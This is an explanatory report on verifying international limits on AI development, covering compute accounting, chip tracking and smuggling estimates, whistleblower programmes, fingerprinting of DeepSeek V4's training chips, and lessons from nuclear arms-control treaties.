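In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Two companies are now trying to build working equipment from some of the designs.

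Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, the method for comparing a model's replies with a recomputed version. It therefore tests whether a verifier can capture traffic and then reproduce the inference behind it. The company is also working on power analysis and tap design. Its description of the pilot includes no results.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is installing equipment on two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses its machines for real work. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists three kinds of claim to test: where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model they have loaded. To check how the chips are used, a device in the cluster compares a signed list of declared jobs with measurements of power and network traffic.

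Testers at the host institute will then attack the system by trying to fake power readings, forge attestation reports and send data through hidden channels. They write their own plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Before the tests, the two sides agree how to publish the results, including failures. This is a better test than a demonstration by the builder, who has no reason to look hard for weaknesses. The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has so far published its design and targets but no findings.

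One of the targets is to estimate the chips' computation from their power use with an error of at most 10%. Meeting it would be useful, but a 10% error on a large cluster could still be a lot of computation. In the accounting example, 10% of capacity is 3.1×10²⁴ operations, more than was used to train PaLM. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to extend the system to 100,000.

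Amodo also publishes a progress report on the field. According to Lucid's summary, the underlying algorithms have advanced considerably, but almost nothing else needed for a deployed system has. The report grades four areas as "not on track": the security of the machines that repeat the work, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are correctly installed, and physical security and audits. Attempts to break the recomputation method have not started.

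Both companies stand to gain if governments fund this work. Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, admits to "talking our own book" in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. This financial interest makes the poor grades in Amodo's own report more credible as a description of the technology, although they also support the case for more funding.

| Tool | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
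| Compute accounting | The arithmetic, and declared figures to put into it | A reliable upper limit on utilisation |
| Rerunning training segments | A method that works when the developer is honest | Tests that detect forged records, and a cluster both sides trust |
| Logs on the chip | Security features on some current chips | Firmware that saves weights, and protection against the chip's owner |
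| Network taps | A pilot on one rack | Assurance of correct installation, and a way to explain all traffic |
| Power sensors | A prototype under construction for 16 chips | Proof that the owner can't fake or disguise the readings |
| Slow outside connections | Parts that need only minor changes | Continuous inspection of the cables |

Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could probably get around the chip-based and device-based layers until research had advanced much further, while whistleblower programmes and interviews needed little preparation. The pilots have not yet changed that. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that if states agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, and that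 better tools would let them switch the machines back on for permitted work.

### Distributed training and heavy inference

Even with perfect measurements, a government would still have to decide what to count. Training thresholds work well if a dangerous model needs one enormous training run in one enormous data centre, but both assumptions are becoming less accurate.

Developers can spread a training run over several sites, and engineers have reduced the traffic this requires by compressing the updates and exchanging them less often. If compression shrinks the terabyte in the earlier example a thousandfold, a group of chips can send its update over the slow connection in about 42 minutes instead of 29 days. A connection limit that looks safe today may therefore fail when software improves, and inspectors would have to keep lowering it until it interfered with ordinary customers.

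Distributed training also undermines exemptions for small data centres. Scher and Thiergart think that a state evading an agreement would split its training run across many small sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. At 40% utilisation, one site would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 58 days. Two would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in less than ten months, if the connection between them didn't slow the training. Unexplained operations add up across sites in the same way. If twenty clusters each leave an unremarkable 3.5%, or 1.1×10²⁴ operations, unaccounted for, the total is 2.2×10²⁵.

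Inference causes a different problem because developers increasingly use it to make models more capable. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem, and the developer trains it on the useful ones. Suppose the model from the accounting example generates 10¹³ tokens of attempts and then trains on the best tenth. Generating them takes 2 × 5×10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 10²⁵ operations, while the training takes only 3×10²⁴. A rule that counts only the operations used to change the weights would count less than a quarter of the total. The developer could also generate the attempts in a data centre that it had truthfully declared to be "inference only".

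Recomputing a model's replies would not reveal whether they were later used as training data, because the replies did come from the declared model. The verifier would have to find out what happened to the text afterwards. A government could instead count the generation of training data towards the threshold. That would close the gap in the rule but make the claim harder to check, since someone would have to trace where each large batch of text went. Some of the gain in ability needs no further training. AISI found that a bigger computing budget improves a finished model's performance, so a model below every training threshold can become more dangerous when its owner runs it for longer.

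Scher and Thiergart focused on the first, most computation-heavy stage of training and accepted that agreements might later have to cover inference and the later stages of training. MIRI goes further and argues that totals, such as a model's training operations or the share of computing power spent on inference, are too coarse to detect secret AI development. It wants evidence that identifies every individual job. That would support many more kinds of rule, but it requires the taps, storage and sealed environments that are furthest from ready. Totals are still useful for a simple limit on very large runs. The limit must leave a wide margin for uncertain utilisation, and the verifier must know about all the sites that could be cooperating and add up their work.

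## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

Adding up the work of declared sites achieves little if a large one is missing from the list. A developer can support a claim about a training run by handing over its records, but no record or demonstration can establish that it has no other data centres. The verifier has to search for them, and a thorough search that finds nothing is more reassuring than a cursory one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden data centre. If its search would find such a site 60% of the time and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If the search would find one only 25% of the time, the chance falls to about 16%.

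Verifiers can search for undeclared data centres or track the chips. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because a secret data centre may be hard to spot, training can be distributed across many small sites, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would locate each chip once, at the factory or in a declared data centre, and then use cameras or signals from the chip to make sure it stays there. Chips that left the factory before monitoring began are harder to track because someone has to find them first.

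### Sales and customs records

The simplest way to look for undeclared chips is to compare the number a company has imported with the number found at its sites. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company "counted every one" of the chips.

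Sales records are useful only if the seller cooperates. A government that wanted to count Huawei's chips would depend on the Chinese company itself for the figures. This gap in the records is still fairly small, because Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

A verifier can compare two countries' customs records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also differ for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, and the comparison fails if smugglers mislabel a shipment in both countries' records. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers that the shipper had declared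 as computer components, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

Searching individual documents uncovers much less. The American non-profit C4ADS traced $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips along Southeast Asian routes between 2022 and 2025. It counted only chips named in the documents, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume (C4ADS, 2026).

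### Satellites, electricity and intelligence

A large AI data centre is hard to hide from above. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts start from news, permits and company statements, then search satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The number and size of the cooling fans indicate how much heat the building can shed, and so how much power its computers draw. At a Google building in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Dividing the computers' power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips. Thermal images from drones can help show when a site starts operating.

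Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site it estimates at 100 megawatts therefore probably draws between 71 and 140. Its entry for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, *Huawei Horinger* (2026), gives 170 megawatts and computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites are in the United States, and their owners were not trying to hide them, so this is not a detection rate for secret sites in a rival state. A government with its own satellites could search more widely but would face some of the same obstacles. For example, Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it misses many sites below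 100 megawatts. A cheating state might use 5,000-chip sites, which would each need about 6 megawatts, assuming 700 watts per chip plus about 74% for other equipment. Twenty of these sites would hold 100,000 chips.

Inspectors can use electricity data to identify false buyers as well as hidden data centres. US prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Bangkok that passed them on to China. Officials quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* think Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space that the servers needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a "red flag". Servers can arrive before the building is ready, so a shortage of power justifies an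 inspection but does not prove smuggling. Grid records are less useful if the site generates its own electricity or if the rival state keeps the records.

Intelligence agencies can use informants, hacking and intercepted signals without the other side's consent. Baker and colleagues note that outsiders find such evidence hard to verify, partly because agencies protect their sources. Technical leads can also be incomplete. Lava, an Israeli security company, found 32 banned Nvidia B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom through Nvidia's monitoring software, which can often be reached from outside. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

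### An estimate of smuggled chips

Epoch AI combined much of this evidence to estimate how many chips smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

One half of the method starts from chips that went missing outside China. Indictments and press investigations allege the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. Epoch AI discounts this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that it thinks has come to light. Its median estimate of that share is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips, and Epoch AI bases its estimate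 partly on the rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 of the alleged chips reached China, for example, the true total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 190,000 at 80%.

The other half multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two halves gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both rely on press investigations, and some of the same chips may appear in both.

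CNAS (2025) used online listings and similar evidence for an earlier estimate, which Epoch AI gives as 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The research company SemiAnalysis puts the total at over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware, possibly 1.5 million chips. However, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* explains that SemiAnalysis has not published enough of its method for others to check the estimate. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and cites recent court cases that involve less than 0.5% of its products. Those cases exclude any smuggling that investigators missed, which is the amount in dispute.

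For a verifier, the width of the range matters more than the median. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap of 1.3 million, or about 130 clusters of the size in the compute-accounting example. The estimate also doesn't show where the chips are, and many of them may be in publicly known data centres.

### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

A chip that can sign messages can help to show where it is. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes t milliseconds, the chip is therefore at most

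200 × t / 2 = 100t km

away. A 10-millisecond round trip puts it within about 1,000 km. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal arrive early. Radio links are about half as fast again as fibre, so a verifier who suspects a state of building one should allow 1,500 km.

Whether that is accurate enough depends on the place. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 km from mainland China, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there rules China out. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not rule it out. Cables take detours and routers add delays, so even a chip that hasn't been tampered with usually appears further away than it is. Adding landmark servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export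 control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with Nvidia's H100 chips, which shows that existing chips can give the signed replies. The precision in ordinary use will depend on the network, and Lucid's pilot should show whether such checks withstand attack.

Anyone who extracts the private key can put it in another device near the landmark server and respond from there. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, so the check works only if a long failure to respond triggers an inspection. Sometimes the cause will be a broken server. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A customer in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip moving.

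Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, which customers install themselves, estimates where chips are from data they report and from network delays. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes it as mostly voluntary until recently, but on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US must use it. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia says tens of millions of its chips are in service in approved countries, so the tool covers less than 1% of them.

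Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but smugglers have fooled inspectors before. In the Supermicro case, the accused allegedly used a hair dryer to peel serial-number stickers off real servers and put them on dummies. The dummies could not have passed a check that required a signed reply. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that inspections often fall to local salespeople, who have an incentive to overlook problems.

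### The Chip Security Act and its critics

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require a mechanism for location tracking or inventory monitoring on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Either would satisfy the bill, but an inventory that the customer fills in is much weaker evidence than a signed reply. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century.

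An industry group that includes Nvidia objected that chip tracking was untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia's own tool suggests that tracking is feasible, but doesn't show that it has been tested against a determined smuggler. In August 2026 Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China, which casts doubt on Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's argument that such servers are too big to smuggle.

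China objects that a chip that reports to an American company could also spy for it or shut down on command. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A location check needs only a signature and a clock, and can reveal a chip's general area without giving an address. But a Chinese buyer has no easy way to confirm that the software does nothing else. Under an agreement between the two countries, both would need to inspect the code and would probably need to run their own landmark servers.

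### Employees who know

A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and engineers, and any of them might talk. If 200 insiders each have a 1% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Insiders do not decide independently, because they work for the same employer, fear the same police and hear the same justification for the project. Suppose that in half of all such projects everyone is too frightened or loyal to report, and in the other half each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of at least one report falls to 49%. If nobody would report in nine projects out of ten, and each insider in the remaining one has a 10% chance of reporting, the chance of a report falls to 10%. Managers can also keep most of the staff from learning that the site is undeclared. If only 20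 of the 200 know, and each has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of a report is 18% even if they decide independently.

Rewards and protection are meant to make each potential informant more likely to come forward. The US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Under the bill, as described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, people with original information about illegal chip exports could report it to the Commerce Department's export control bureau through a secure platform. If the report led to a fine, they would receive 10–30% of it, so a $100 million fine would earn an informant at least $10 million. Employers could not dismiss or harass informants, and the bureau would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Large rewards also attract false reports, which the bureau would need staff to sort through.

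Some protections for AI employees are already in force. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower directive, from August 2026, to people who report breaches of the act. Neither law offers a reward, and SB 53 would not cover an electrician who notices an undeclared server hall. The main limitation is that these laws restrain employers and cannot protect an engineer in a secret state project from the state. An agreement between rivals would therefore need a way for witnesses to report abroad and, if necessary,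 leave with their families.

Inspectors can interview staff without waiting for someone to volunteer information. An inspector could separately ask an electrician how many racks were installed, a purchasing clerk how many were bought and an engineer how many were used, and then compare the answers. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews are less useful when staff can lie well. Lie detectors might eventually help, though a government could also abuse them.

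### Which chips trained DeepSeek V4?

DeepSeek released its V4 models in 2026. US officials alleged that it had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for sale to China, but they published no technical evidence. In December 2025, the news site The Information had reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on thousands of chips that smugglers dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia called such claims "far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not comment, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

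Better evidence came from the models themselves. On November 12, 2026, Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, an analysis by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers generated from a seed. The chip divides this work among its processing units, so the position of each number depends on how many units the chip has. With 48 units, for example, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 it fills 1, 41 and 81. Training changes most of the numbers, but some survive, such as those for symbols that never occur in the training data.

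DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, then repeated the calculation on real chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that a Blackwell B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers in V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model. An older H100 reproduced none of them, but it did reproduce the surviving numbers in DeepSeek's previous model, V3. For V4-Pro, the larger model, a specially configured AMD chip remains a possible explanation.

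Evidence about Chinese chips does not contradict this. In June a Huawei-led team claimed to have trained DeepSeek's largest V4 model further on 1,000 Huawei chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*), but this was a later stage of training, after DeepSeek had already built the model. DeepSeek reportedly plans to make Huawei chips its core training hardware for V5 in 2027, which suggests that they did not play that role for V4.

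| Claim about V4-Flash | State of the public evidence |
|---|---|
| A Blackwell chip generated its starting numbers | Strong, though outsiders have not fully repeated the tests on physical chips |
| Blackwell chips trained it | Likely, since DeepSeek had little reason to switch chips after the start, but unproven |
| The chips were in China | A press report, which the model's files can neither confirm nor refute |
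| DeepSeek broke export rules | Not established, because it could have rented chips abroad |

Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, notes that US rules generally allowed Chinese companies to use rented chips in foreign data centres until the Commerce Department began to restrict this in November 2026. To find out where V4's chips were, a verifier would need location records for the chips, the rental contracts or a witness. DePue's method may also work only for models that already exist, because a developer that knows about it can generate the starting numbers on an older chip and then train on any chip.

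## Checking compliance between rival states

A government that suspects one of its own developers of breaking the rules can get a court order, search the offices and prosecute anyone who lies. If it suspects a rival state, it can only ask questions, watch from outside or threaten to leave the agreement. US officials, for example, could accuse DeepSeek of using restricted chips, but they could not order a company in China to open its records.

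Rival states that cannot check each other's compliance may fail to reach an agreement even when both would gain from one. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause frontier AI development if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, partly because China might continue.

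### A prover that nobody can compel

States can partly make up for the lack of a court by attaching consequences to refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming that a state that won't cooperate is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treating the refusal itself as a violation. But a state may refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who kept obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq. He feared that they would reveal how his security services worked and that foreign powers would use this to attack his regime, so his obstruction was not necessarily evidence of weapons.

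The state being checked may also control the hardware, so it can guard the buildings and give its engineers months alone with a chip. Harack and colleagues think no civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking skills. The verifier's equipment is suspect too, because nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. This makes it hard to disprove China's suspicion that American chips contain backdoors, and Americans could suspect the same of Chinese chips.

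Inspectors can also act as spies. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, they may want to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and how busy they are. A rival would learn from the same facts how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis, and which sites do national-security work.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven.

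Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, stresses that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 75 tremors a year look suspicious and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose at random, three visits have a 19% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 40% chance. The four extra visits would roughly double the chance of detection, but they would also give the other side four more opportunities to spy.

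The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspectors to verify.

### Better detection can expose more

Daley applies this history to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and allow monitoring of it. Both could keep developing AI, and each would have warning of what the other was doing. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong.

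Even very limited records can reveal a lot. Reports confirming that each run complied would show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Patterns of chip failures would show how reliable the country's computing base is. An analyst could combine these with satellite images, electricity use, hiring and scientific papers to estimate when the next model was due. The prover also has to worry about what a future AI system might infer from data the verifier has stored.

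Better AI helps the verifier catch a forbidden run but also makes inspection riskier for the prover. If the prover responds by releasing less information, the verifier has more doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more inspection. Daley's central claim is that progress on one of these familiar problems can make another worse.

One remedy would be to let the inspected state check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls this "filterability" but says nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state.

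States could also report less often, but they would get less warning. If a forbidden run takes 60 days and inspectors examine the records every 90 days, the run can finish before anyone looks. Examining them every 15 days would leave time to respond. However, Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of a check rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so this would cost about six times as much. It would also give the other side six times as many reports to analyse.

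No verification technique helps if one side doesn't want the agreement. A state that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival, though the rival might welcome the warning.

### What made a missile treaty work

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to intrusive checks under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Harack and colleagues attribute the treaty's success partly to new ways of verifying missiles and partly to years of detailed negotiation about one kind of weapon. One difficulty was telling a banned missile from a very similar one that the treaty allowed.

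The two sides also accepted that some doubt would remain. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that absolute verification did not exist but the treaty's successive layers of procedures were good enough. The treaty's end in 2019 supported Iklé's warning that detection alone does not secure compliance. The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a violation.

Missiles are easier to verify than computation because inspectors can count them and watch their owner destroy them. Inspectors can count chips too, but the same chip can switch between permitted and forbidden work. Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. A large data centre is easy to see, but commercial, military and forbidden work may all take place inside it.

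### Which agreements states could check

Harack and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five families and estimate how well states could verify each. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty might still have to cover.

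| Family | Example | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Telling another state about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Transfer resources | Giving another state AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources | A joint project with an international goal | Yes | Yes |
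| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to an AI emergency | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centres | Rules on training and inference | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

The last two rows are related, but compliance looks much easier to check for data centres than for weapons. A data centre stays in one place and its owner can let inspectors in, whereas weapons move around and armies are reluctant to reveal where their weapons are or how they work.

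Two methods can make rules on data centres verifiable: confidential computing on existing chips, and new network taps that make commitments to all the data passing through them.

Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could inspect them closely or even make them together. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design the features and then replace much of the existing stock of chips.

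A complete system would also need secure buildings, inspections and tests. Serious work would have to begin at least a year, and perhaps a few years, before full verification could start. These are expert forecasts, and no results from the 2026 equipment pilots confirm them yet.

### From records to a yes or no

The scheme that Harack and colleagues propose lets a state show that its computing followed the rules without showing the other side its models or data:

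1. Inspectors from both states examine the prover's data centre and confirm that the machines and cables match an agreed plan. They add seals and sensors so that they will notice later changes.
2. While the machines work, the chips or network devices produce commitments to the code, data and results. The verifier receives the commitments, and the prover keeps the underlying records.
3. The prover sends encrypted records to a second data centre on neutral ground, which both states have inspected and continue to monitor. The verifier sends its secret tests there.
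4. Computers at the neutral site confirm that the records match the earlier commitments. They then run the tests on the real records, for example to look for forbidden training data.
5. Both sides learn whether the work complied, and the neutral site deletes the records.

Each yes-or-no result is one bit, so a thousand results a year would total 125 bytes, about as much as one text message. That answers part of Daley's objection, since the results would reveal very little about a model. But the verifier would still learn from the building inspections, the number of declared sites and the timing of the commitments.

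If software can't settle a question, human assessors could read some of the records inside the neutral site and report only their verdict, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides could see from outside. Because assessors would remember what they read, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for any state or leading AI company for several years. In an extreme case, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which would rarely be workable.

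Armies pose a further problem because they don't want rivals to know where their chips are. One speculative answer is to put the chips in a sealed shipping container. Both sides would inspect the container, and the owner would then move it to a secret place while it kept sending data. A rival might still find it by causing a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing the effect on the container's sensors.

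No existing system does all of this. The scheme works only for rules that a digital test can check. It also can't, by itself, verify the work of an AI model that uses outside tools such as the internet, because data can enter and leave through them. This is a serious gap because agents that rely on such tools now do so much AI work.

### Inspectors in place of equipment

Scher and Thiergart accept that most of the ideal technology is not ready, but argue that physical access can often replace it. For example, inspectors with cameras could start tracking chips immediately, before secure location checks are ready.

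AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could police a slowdown in AI development by working alongside the staff of laboratories and data centres, questioning them and examining the equipment by hand. The article compares hiding an unapproved training run from these inspectors to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison is fair for declared sites, but a state that wanted to cheat could train its models at a site the inspectors didn't know about.

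Inspectors are available sooner than new equipment, but they see more than the equipment would. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have the political will to admit them, which was missing in 1963. Constant inspection also burdens ordinary work. AI chips often fail, and Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector may have to watch each repair to make sure nobody tampers with the machine. If 5% of the chips in a 10,000-chip cluster failed each year, that would mean about ten supervised repairs a week.

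States could begin with inspectors and interviews, then reduce the inspectors' access as reliable devices become available. Harack and colleagues think personnel-based checks could start comparatively quickly and later run alongside the devices, but they would not make a major agreement depend on such checks alone.

### When the evidence is unclear

Few findings will prove that a state has cheated. A missing record, for example, may result from a violation or a broken disk. Baker and colleagues suggest more intrusive checks and partial penalties, in addition to the clarification, closer investigation and emergency shutdowns already mentioned. With these options, a verifier doesn't have to choose between ignoring a problem and ending the agreement.

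Studies of arms control recommend sending requests for clarification to a permanent commission of experts from both sides, who can deal with misunderstandings before politicians get involved.

A closer investigation, with more samples, interviews and analysts, disrupts the prover's work, so the prover has a reason to keep careful records from the start.

The next step is to relax the limits on what the verifier may see. A test could output more than a yes or no, though a few kilobytes might be enough to leak an algorithm. People could also read the records directly, starting with the prover's own employees. As a last resort, the verifier's inspectors could read the prover's code.

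An emergency shutdown would stop a violation on the declared machines, but not on hidden ones, and it could be very expensive.

Finally, states could impose part of a penalty when they are only partly convinced that a violation occurred. This would discourage a state from spreading one large violation over many small, doubtful incidents. Suppose that ten unrelated incidents each have a 30% chance of being a real violation. The chance that at least one is real is 97%, but nobody can say which. The state would face no penalty if only proven violations were punished, but three full penalties in total if each incident brought 30% of the full penalty.

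An honest state with unreliable equipment would also pay those penalties, which is another reason to measure the false-alarm rate beforehand.

### What the proposals of 2026 would require

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build frontier models published an open letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, warned that society "may need the option to buy time". Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* quotes their request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

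Some researchers are especially concerned that AI systems will take over much of the work of designing and training their successors. To control the speed of that process directly, a verifier would have to check how much AI research each country's AI systems were doing, or how fast that research was advancing. No known method can do this reliably between rival states. An agent that designs a training experiment may use the same chips and tools as one that writes software for a customer.

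A cap on the computing power used for training would be easier to check, and compute accounting could eventually verify compliance within a margin of error. But computing power is only a proxy for what the signatories want to control, because better algorithms can speed up progress without more of it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, since weaker American models would slow China's progress too. The companies that have to prove compliance would then be American, and a court could compel them to cooperate.

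At their Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Each side can easily send test messages to confirm that the channel works. But neither can reliably confirm that the other reports every incident, because an incident inside a closed network may leave no trace outside it.

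CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump also said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to its rival. His position fits Daley's warning that the leading country may see little benefit in being monitored.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement released after the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's news agency quotes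 Xi only on the broader aim of keeping AI under human control.

The United States and China had reached a firmer understanding in 2024, when both governments put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024).

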